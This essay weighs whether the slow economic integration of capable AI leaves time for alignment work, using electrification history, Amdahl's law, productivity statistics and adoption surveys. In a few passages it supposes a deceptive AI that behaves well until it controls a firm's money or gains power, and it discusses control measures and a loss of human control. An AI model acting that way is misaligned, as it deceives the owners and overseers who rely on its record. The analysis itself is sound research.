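# The lag between AI capability and economic integration, and whether it gives time for alignment work

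## The argument that slow adoption gives time for alignment work

A technology's deployment lag is the time between when it first works and when firms and institutions have reorganised around it and depend on it. For electricity and computers, that took decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a similar lag after a highly capable AI system arrives, and a few conclude that people could use this time to make such systems safe before much depends on them. If so, the date on which someone first builds a very capable system matters less than most AI forecasting assumes. But anyone who counts on the lag will start the safety work too late if that conclusion is wrong.

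Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because a system that only appears to do what people want can pass many of the same tests as one that really does. Suppose an AI runs a company well for three years and then, once it controls enough of the company's money, spends that money on something the firm's owners never wanted. Until then, its record would look exactly like a trustworthy system's.

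Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that AGI, human-level AI, transformative AI and superintelligence each mean different things to different people, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. One common definition of AGI is a unified system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University point out that this target keeps moving, because once machines do a task, its value drops, people turn to other tasks, and the list of economically valuable tasks changes. A looser definition, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work, is better for questions about adoption. The word "nearly" allows for exceptions. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, its author notes that perhaps 1% of fully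 remote jobs might stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, and that this would not affect the features of AI that matter.

### From capability to integration

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require changes to social norms, laws and the structure of firms.

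Translation shows how these stages can move at different speeds. Large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation application, so innovation follows closely on invention. A hospital that decides to use the application with patients has adopted it. For the technology to diffuse through medicine, many hospitals have to make the same decision, and they may also have to settle what happens to their interpreters and who is responsible if a dose is mistranslated. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the later stages in the same way, separating users learning a tool from structural, organisational or legal change, which often takes collective action.

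The capability date is when a system that can do a given kind of work first exists, even if nobody outside the developer can use it. Release is when outsiders get access. Before release, the developer may already be using the system for its own research, which is called internal deployment. Adoption happens at different times for different users, since each decides separately. Economic integration comes last, when firms and institutions have reorganised around the technology and would struggle to give it up. The deployment lag is the time from the capability date to economic integration. During this lag there is a capability overhang, a gap between what existing systems could do and what people use them for.

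Companies can release AI systems quickly even when integration is slow. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes a company pushing an untested update of its AI to the users of a hugely influential website, and cites this as a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety concerns slow diffusion. The case is good evidence of how carelessly a company can release a system, but weaker evidence of how soon hospitals or banks would come to rely on one.

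### Where the argument comes from

In a 2021 post, Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, gave three reasons to expect that powerful AI is a long way off. The first was that most technologies take decades to get from first development to wide impact. The second was that people overestimate how general recent progress is, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected that a solution to chess would carry over to other tasks. The third was that regulation could slow AI, as it had slowed nuclear power. Barnett concluded that it was hard to see transformative AI developments arriving within fifty years. Some readers agreed that such delays were real but thought they would add about five years.

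This claim about when AI will have large effects does not by itself imply anything about alignment. A critic could say the lag doesn't matter because the danger begins when someone develops AGI, not when the economy runs on it. A summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, argued in response that people can still intervene until the technology becomes widely impactful, so the date of wide impact should guide decisions. The summary allowed for an exception. If an AI system could improve itself and achieve all its goals very quickly, the development date would be the right one to forecast, but there seemed to be no obvious argument for that outcome.

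The argument depends on that short reply, which assumes that the harm will not come until AI is widely adopted across the economy. This assumption turns an observation about how slowly technologies are adopted into a claim about how long people have to act.

Barnett later shortened his timelines. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he put his median date for transformative AI at about 2047 and cut the delay he expected from regulation from twenty years to between three and ten, though he still thought other people underrated that delay. This does limited damage to the argument, because the newsletter's step needs a real lag after the capability date, whether that date is 2030 or 2070. If anything, an early date makes the lag more important, since the lag is then a larger share of the remaining time.

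Narayanan and Kapoor have since become the best-known defenders of slow diffusion, but they do not conclude from it that there is time to solve alignment. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this leaves individuals, institutions and policymakers "many points of leverage". They add that this would hold even if AI capabilities became self-improving. These claims are useful to someone who hopes for time to do alignment work. But their own case for safety, as the *Guide* states it, is that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this does not look especially hard. Their proposed tools include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. On their view, safety does not depend on a breakthrough in alignment, so the world does not need extra time to make one. They also leave military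 AI out of their analysis and decline to say what comes after the advanced AI they describe. Anyone who uses their account of diffusion to argue that there is time to solve alignment has to supply the missing premises.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Economic integration of a new technology takes years from the capability date.
2. This will hold for highly capable AI too.
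3. Catastrophic harm (mass death, say, or a permanent loss of human control) waits for integration.
4. No more dangerous system arrives in the meantime.
5. People spend the time on alignment work, and the work succeeds.

If all five hold, researchers don't need to have solved alignment by the time the first highly capable system exists. They could do much of the work afterwards, by studying the system itself, and still be in time to prevent a catastrophe. That would change what funders and governments should do now, since work that has to wait for the real system would no longer come too late.

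The argument needs its first premise, that adoption lags capability, because without a lag there is no extra time for alignment work. This premise also has the most historical support. According to *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, new technologies usually take longer to spread than even the most sophisticated observers expect, though AI should spread faster than electricity did. A lag shorter than the historical one would leave less time for alignment work, but would still leave some.

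If the second premise fails, the history is still accurate, but it is no longer evidence that AI adoption will be slow. Critics immediately replied to Barnett's post that a real AGI would be more like a highly skilled immigrant looking for a job than a new kind of machine. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing that economic impact would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because developing applications and getting them adopted would still take time.

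The argument is in more trouble if the third premise fails, because the lag would then be the wrong thing to measure, however long it was. A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* made this point against Barnett. The commenter argued that regulation may well delay the broad deployment of AI without much affecting the date at which AI could threaten human existence, and that most of the economy may still be unautomated when that date comes. Another reader objected that a tax on the specialised chips that AI developers use would surely give more time. The commenter agreed, but thought rules that slow development were much harder to bring about than rules that protect jobs. This exchange seems to me to show the disagreement most clearly, because both sides accept that regulation causes delay but differ over which date it delays.

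A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* would not expect significant automation of the economy before "the point of no return" if powerful AI came within about four years.

The same comment is also relevant to the fourth premise. The commenter thinks AI systems will not stay at human level for very long, because AI will itself improve the algorithms. This is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If it moves quickly, then by the time researchers finish their work on one system, the danger could come from another. Some of what they learned would probably carry over, but nobody can predict how much.

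The fifth premise is about what people will do, so findings about the speed of diffusion cannot establish it. In a later exchange about his post, Barnett suggested one reason to expect adopters to insist on some alignment work. He argued that large corporations will not make an AI their chief executive merely because it acts like one, but will wait until they are very confident that it is reliable, robust and aligned. If he is right, part of the lag exists because alignment is unfinished, and companies selling AI have a commercial reason to finish it. But customers judge an AI by its behaviour, so they would also accept one that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. Their demand for proof would therefore not cover the hardest part of the problem, which is telling such a system from an aligned one.

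### Usable time

The first four premises are about dates, so their combined effect comes down to a subtraction. Usable time is the part of the deployment lag in which alignment work can still prevent the harm in question:

**usable time = the earliest of (integration, first possible catastrophe, arrival of a more dangerous successor) − capability date**

"First possible catastrophe" means the earliest date at which the system could cause catastrophic harm by any route, including routes that need no customers. If that date is the same as the capability date, usable time is zero, however slowly the economy adopts the system.

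Take an invented case. A highly capable system exists in 2028, the economy integrates it by 2036, and a more dangerous successor arrives in 2030. Assume for now that neither system's predecessor offers an earlier route to catastrophe. The deployment lag is eight years, but the usable time is two. Changing one date at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case (capability date 2028 throughout) | Integration | First possible catastrophe | More dangerous successor | Usable time |
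|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2036 | 2036 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Integration takes ten years longer | 2046 | 2046 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Successor comes three years later | 2036 | 2036 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Catastrophe possible without integration | 2036 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| No successor until after integration | 2036 | 2036 | 2040 | 8 years |

In the second case, ten more years of slow adoption add no time for alignment work, but delaying the successor by three years adds three years. The whole lag is usable only in the last case, which is the case the newsletter assumes.

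The subtraction leaves out alignment work done before 2028, which may be most of the work. It also treats the successor's arrival as a hard deadline. One could instead add the successor's own adoption lag, starting in 2030, but that gives more time only if the successor also can't cause a catastrophe until it is integrated into the economy, which is less likely for a more dangerous system.

The dates are also linked. Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that friction in deployment also slows development, because it lengthens each round of improvement and weakens the economic and political incentive for the next. *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that developers cannot build AGI in isolation from the world in which it has to work. If either is right, slow adoption would delay the successor as well as integration, and the second row of the table would understate the value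 of slow adoption. Internal deployment counteracts this effect, because a developer can use its 2028 system to build the next one while other businesses are still deciding whether to buy the first.

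## Why putting a capable technology to work takes years

History supports the first premise, but the slow adoption of past technologies isn't enough to predict whether the next one will be slow too. It helps to know what work people had to do after a machine worked and before the economy depended on it, because AI might speed up some of that work and leave the rest as slow as before.

### Capability and reliability

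A system can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, gets each step right 99% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. It will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a firm that wants to hand the task over has to know how often the agent fails, how much damage a failure would do, and whether anyone would notice in time.

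In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap" and describe it as a major barrier to useful agents. Two of their examples are booking travel and answering customers' questions. Mistakes in these tasks do far less harm than mistakes in driving, but still too much for a firm to let an agent learn by making them on its customers. Agents have become much more capable since the essay was published in 2025, so its examples may become outdated sooner than its reasoning.

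Turning a model into a product that people can rely on takes time, and test scores hide how large the gap between the two is. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is very weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models do best. Simple tasks such as sorting legal requests by area of law are easy to grade. Automating court filings would change the profession, but filings are hard to grade because good lawyers would disagree about strategy. The only sure test, they argue, is to build the product and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. Someone has to do this for each use, and it takes far longer than running a benchmark.

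### Fitting a general system to one firm

Much of what an organisation's staff know is not written down. An experienced claims clerk at an insurer may know that one garage always overstates its repairs, that a certain manager wants to see any claim involving a lawyer, and that the "date of loss" field in the old database actually holds the date of the phone call reporting the loss. Training a model on public text doesn't give it this information, however capable the model is.

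Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the rounds of trial and correction have to happen separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy slows this down, because a firm may not want to send its records to an AI company, and in health care the law may forbid it. Deployment also requires ordinary software. Social media recommendation systems use quite general machine-learning models, but people wrote the code around those models by hand, and it can come to about a million lines. AI systems now write such code well, so this part of the delay may be the first to shrink.

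### What the first electric motors replaced

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology that worked long before it raised productivity. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1900, about two decades after Edison's first central generating stations, electric motors supplied only around 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David pointed out that Edison's breakthroughs were as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when he wrote.

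The design of factories before electricity, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes in detail, helps explain the delay. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

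The first electric motors replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors sat in the basement near the engines they had replaced and turned the same shafts through belts. One of them drove 1,200 looms. This was a reasonable choice for mill owners, who already had the shafts and belts, knew their faults, and needed to change only the power source.

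But this arrangement couldn't save much money. Devine puts fuel or purchased electricity at 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even the full cost of driving the machinery, including equipment and labour, was probably closer to 5% of the total than 10%.

In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. One department could then stop while the others ran, which typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. The large gains came when engineers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. This usually cost somewhat more to install, but owners could arrange machines in the order the work moved through them, and cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who had collected manufacturers' reports, said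 that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Engineers knew by 1901 roughly what electricity could do for a factory, but most factories took another two decades to make full use of it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old buildings. A plant designed around shafts still worked, and replacing it before it wore out would have lost money. Firms mostly adopted the best layouts, with materials moving in a line through a single storey, when they were building new factories anyway. That happened in the 1920s, when investment was high and electricity had become much cheaper. Electric power rose from just over 50% of manufacturing capacity in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital, had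 grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Some factories kept their shafts much longer. Devine describes a shoe factory in Maine that turned its old shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

David and Wright warn against crediting the surge to motors alone, because mass immigration from Europe ended in the same years. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, and firms began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright think motors and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other, so the surge would have been smaller if labour had stayed cheap.

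There is also evidence that factories benefited from electricity earlier than is usually thought. Narayanan and Kapoor write that factory owners saw no substantial efficiency gains from electrification until they redesigned their factories. But *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), on North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It links the slow adoption to the state of electricity transmission and financial markets. Both accounts could be right, since a few early adopters can do well while the national figures hardly move. But they have different implications for AI, because customers already have the internet connections they need to use it. AI adoption therefore has no close equivalent to waiting for a power line, though it clearly does involve waiting for firms to redesign their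 work. Electrification is good evidence that reorganisation is slow, but its forty-year delay shouldn't be attributed to reorganisation alone.

### Why the slowest step sets the pace

The factory owner with free power is an instance of a general rule. If a new technology speeds up one part of a process and the rest stays the same, the rest soon takes up nearly all the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

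**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that the technology takes over, and *s* is how many times faster the technology does that work.

Suppose a process takes 100 days, with its steps done one after another. AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work and does it 100 times faster, in 0.9 days. The other 10 days, perhaps spent on a laboratory test and waiting for a signature, are unchanged. The whole process now takes 10.9 days, so it runs only about 9 times faster. If AI can take over only half the work, the process takes 50.5 days and runs about twice as fast.

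| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up on that share | Days for the whole process | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 10.1 | 9.9 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 6.0 | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.0 | 50 times |

In the third row, making the AI another ten times faster saves less than a day. In the fourth, giving it half of the remaining ten days of work nearly doubles the overall speed. Past a certain point, improving AI at the work it already does matters much less than what happens to the rest.

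It can be hard to say in advance what the remaining work is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Projections now show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular thing anyone has identified. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, a forecaster who lists a radiologist's tasks and ticks off those AI can do will overestimate *p*.

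Critics of slow diffusion could also fairly object that the formula holds only for a firm that fits AI into its existing process. Factory owners got their gains of 20 or 30% by changing the other 95% of their costs, which the formula would have treated as fixed. A firm that rebuilds its process around AI may remove the signature altogether.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm around a new technology takes work before it adds to measured output. For example, a firm whose staff work 100 hours a week and make one unit an hour might spend 10 of those hours on redesign for a year, mapping the old process, retraining people and moving the data. Weekly output would fall to 90 units. After the redesign, all 100 hours would go back into production and yield 120 units, a gain at the low end of what Crocker reported for electric factories.

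| Period | Hours on production | Hours on redesign | Measured output | Output if redesign counts as a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In the official figures, productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. But those figures leave out the staff's work on the redesign, which produced a better way of running the firm. If that work is worth as much per hour as ordinary production, productivity never fell, and the later rise was 20%.

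Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson generalise this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology (one with uses across most of the economy) needs a lot of investment that national accounts measure badly, such as new processes and skills. Official statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, when firms earn returns on the unrecorded investments. On a graph, the error first dips and then rises, like the letter J. When they adjusted US data for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. In their 2018 working-paper version, they reported a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found a stronger effect for software than for hardware. They also estimated the effect for AI, which was then small but growing.

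The J-curve means that some of the apparent lag is measurement error. Firms may be well into reorganising around a technology while measured productivity stays flat or even falls. People who use productivity figures to judge how much time is left to finish alignment work before the economy depends on AI may see those figures rise only after firms have done most of the reorganising.

### Safety testing, liability and regulation

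Where mistakes can injure people, even a finished product that fits the firm may have to wait until someone shows that it is safe. Not all of that work can be done in a laboratory. For example, Epic, a US company that sells software for patient records, built a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the model looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

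They trace the failure to the model's inputs, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so this input predicts sepsis very well in old records, which cover the whole illness. On a ward it is useless as a warning, because a doctor who has prescribed the drugs already suspects the infection. More testing on similar records would have given the same misleadingly good result.

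Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 applications that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none use the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They give safety as a major reason, because the behavior of more complex models is harder to foresee in use. This is reasonable evidence for the fields they studied, though it comes from their own earlier work, and they say more research on the lag and its causes would help.

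Developers are much less cautious when they think little is at stake. Microsoft released an early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", that behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. This sort of delay depends on who would bear the consequences of a mistake. *Lab vs. Life* lists several ways safety can slow a company down: existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences, and fear of lawsuits or a public backlash. A company that expects none of these to apply has little reason to wait.

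Regulation may also come after adoption. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and many people think automated high-frequency trading played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that governments can regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. I think it also counts somewhat against them, because automated trading had already spread through one of the world's most consequential markets before the curbs existed.

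### Learning that only use can supply

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and according to *Lab vs. Life* it became better than any human in history after three hours of training. Driverless cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produces better data for improving the software. But that process took over two decades. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed because a bad move in a simulated game hurts nobody. A car company has to show that each version is reasonably safe before it puts more cars on more difficult roads.

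Some of what the companies had to learn would have been hard to guess. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, kept idle cars in a reserved parking lot, and when the lot filled up in the middle of the night, the cars began honking at one another and wouldn't stop. An engineer could easily have simulated this, but only after thinking of it. When *Lab vs. Life* came out in 2025, Waymo still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow. By early 2026 it was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including on freeways in some of them, but most of the country still had no such service.

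This kind of delay slows a technology's development as well as its spread, because each version has to go into use before anyone can build a good successor. If a product needs five rounds of use and each round takes two years, it will take ten years, even if engineers could write each new version in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. They doubt societies would allow such experiments to speed up very much, and think societies shouldn't.

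Driverless cars have an advantage over electric factories because a software update can carry a lesson from one car to all the others, whereas each factory owner had to work out a new layout. AI has to learn something only once if it is true everywhere, such as how cyclists behave at junctions. Much less of what it learns about how a particular insurer handles claims can be used elsewhere.

### Delays that may not shrink together

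These causes are of different kinds, and progress in AI acts directly on only some of them.

| Cause of delay | What it holds up | Kind | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable performance | Turning a model into a product | Technical | Better models, cheaper ways to check their work |
| Unwritten knowledge and private data | Making the product work in a given firm | Technical and organisational | Systems that learn on the job, firms that will share data |
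| Redesign of work | The larger gains, beyond the step AI takes over | Organisational | New firms, managers with a strong reason to change |
| Safety approval and liability | Use where mistakes injure people | Legal | Decisions by legislators, regulators and courts |
| Learning from use | The next version of the product | Technical, with a legal limit on its pace | Realistic simulation, more tolerance of risk |

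How much a better AI system would shorten the total lag depends on which delays run in parallel. Suppose a hospital needs three years of technical work to adopt a system and then four years to reorganise around it, while a regulator takes five years to approve it. If approval starts at the same time as the technical work, the total lag is seven years. A better system that needed no technical work would cut the lag to five years, because the hospital would still have to wait for the regulator, and halving the reorganisation time as well would not shorten it further.

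Legal delays can also change without any change in the technology. The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on AI in high-risk uses, and *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that new legislation had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Competition can shorten organisational delays. An online retailer may not be able to put off reorganising for years, as a hospital with no rival nearby can.

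### Decades, if AI stays a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor predict from limits like these that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They argue that developing applications and getting people to use them depend on each other, and that this loop took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet. They expect sectors to move at different speeds, with no single moment at which machines take over a large part of the economy. They present this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. The question here is whether the causes of delay justify the forecast. The measured length of such lags, for AI and for earlier technologies, is a separate question.

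Critics reply that the forecast assumes AI will remain a tool, like a motor, which can't redesign the factory it sits in. *Lab vs. Life*, which is sympathetic to much of the essay, describes three arguments that believers in faster change might make. Earlier technologies required people to restructure their jobs around them, but a capable enough AI might adapt itself to the job as it is. It might also be so useful that people adopt it despite the obstacles. Or a few firms might ignore the obstacles, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and drive their more careful competitors out of business.

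"AI as Normal Technology" openly describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which is partly a prediction and partly advice. That makes it a weak basis for a forecast. If the lag lasts decades partly because firms keep people in charge of each important step, it will last that long only if firms keep choosing to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is plausible while mistakes are frequent. But once a system makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, firms would have a commercial reason to stop paying for the checks.

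An AI that can learn a job as a new employee does would shorten some delays much more than others. It would cut the time needed to fit a system to a firm, and perhaps to redesign the work, but it would do less to speed up a clinical trial or a court case.

This dependence on AI staying a tool makes the lag less useful for alignment work. The case for a lag of decades is strongest if AI remains a closely supervised tool, but in that case Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep it safe without solving alignment. If AI comes to act more like an independent worker, alignment becomes much more urgent, and several of the reasons to expect a long lag become weaker.

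## How long the lag has been, and how long it is for AI so far

Economists have estimated how long dozens of earlier technologies took to spread, and several surveys now track the spread of AI. None of these figures measures the deployment lag directly, because some cover a period that starts too early and most cover one that ends long before an economy depends on the technology.

### Two centuries of adoption

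*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners. For each technology and country, it estimates an adoption lag, the number of years between the technology's invention and its adoption in that country.

Direct records of the year a country first used a technology are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly just after a country takes it up and then slows down. A country whose steamship tonnage was still climbing steeply in 1920 had therefore probably started late. The method dates American adoption of steamships to 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, Argentina's to 1868, Japan's to 1901 and Nigeria's to 1959. But the method often fails, and nearly a third of the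 estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded those and some imprecise ones, which left 836 of the 1,278 estimates.

The average lag was 47 years (45 in the published version of the study, Comin and Hobijn 2010) and the median was 35. Lags began to shorten long before computers existed. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet.

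Later work with more technologies gives similar averages. Comin and Martí Mestieri found 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks and renewable energy and found 41 years for 31 technologies. Some of their estimates are:

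| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

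Solar power and electric cars break the trend mainly because of when the count starts. Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, decades before solar power was cheap enough for most uses, so people spent much of the 56 years improving the technology. The two-year figure for 4G makes adoption look faster than it was, because Fink and colleagues counted everyone who lived within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they used it.

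The trend toward shorter lags describes the past two centuries reasonably well, but it is too loose to predict the lag for a new technology such as AI. In Fink and colleagues' data, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. If that continued, a technology from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have a lag of about eight years. But the same calculation for advanced economies alone gives about ten years, which makes little sense because advanced economies usually adopt first.

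These averages differ from a deployment lag in three ways. They are too long because they start at invention, which can come long before the capability date, and because they include many poor countries, although the economies that matter most for advanced AI are rich. But they also stop when a country first uses a technology, which makes them too short. By that definition, the lag for chatbots is already over almost everywhere, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. The slower stretch from first use to dependence still remains, and for electric motors it took decades even in the United States.

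### Why user counts and dependence give different answers

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). AI models drafted most of this review for the RAND Corporation, and the researchers checked it. ChatGPT's early users had no equipment to buy and no job to redesign, and they could stop the next day without losing anything. The figure is good evidence that people will try a free tool quickly, but very little evidence of how soon a bank would find it hard to operate without one.

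Economists distinguish between how many people or firms use a technology (the extensive margin) and how much each of them uses it (the intensive margin). For example, if 500 out of 1,000 equally large firms use AI for 2% of their work, half of the firms have adopted it, but only 1% of all the firms' work involves AI. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

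How a firm uses AI matters as well as how much it uses. In early 2026, in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished, Gary Rivlin described two ways for an insurer to handle a minor car accident. Most insurers would use AI to speed up the paperwork and keep every layer of human approval. An insurer that redesigned the process could have AI assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and pay almost at once. Both insurers would report in a survey that they use AI, but only the second would struggle to give it up, and only there could a misaligned system pay the wrong people before anyone checked.

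For the alignment argument, the second kind of use is the one to track. Most surveys do not separate it from the first.

### What firms and workers report

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by firms, questioning a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. Until late 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share answering yes, weighted by number of employees, was 11% and had recently fallen by a percentage point. The fall was sharpest among firms with more than 250 staff.

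The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question, because the chatbot isn't used for baking, but it should answer yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the share was about 18% in November 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that it had reached about 22% by July 2026. The 11% and 18% figures are not strictly comparable, because only the first gives large firms more weight. But both date from the same month, so most of the difference must come from the change in the question. The rise from 18% to 22% is better evidence of growth, and it suggests that the decline of autumn 2025 did not last.

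Workers report more use than firms do. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which they introduced in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In late 2024, 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. By August 2025, about 55% of all respondents used it at work or at home, up from about 45% a year earlier. Employees can use a chatbot without their employer knowing, which may explain part of the gap between the worker and firm surveys.

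Bick and colleagues also asked how long people spent using these tools, which comes closer to measuring dependence. They estimate that workers used generative AI during 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. On these figures, most people used AI, but only for a small share of working time.

Executives see a similar pattern in their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, which covers many very small businesses. Yet more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected larger effects over the next three years, including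 a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in employment. These are modest forecasts for a technology that some people expect to do most knowledge work, although executives have no special insight into what future models will be able to do.

The consulting firm McKinsey found faster change among the largest companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share may have stayed flat because agents weren't yet useful enough, or because these firms were still paying for reorganisation, as the productivity J-curve would predict.

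Some surveys are more favourable. Rivlin cites a study by the Wharton business school in which three-quarters of 801 executives reported positive returns on their AI spending. This need not contradict Yotzov and colleagues, because a small project can earn a good return without visibly affecting the whole firm.

Self-reports may also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI has helped them.

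### Software and medicine

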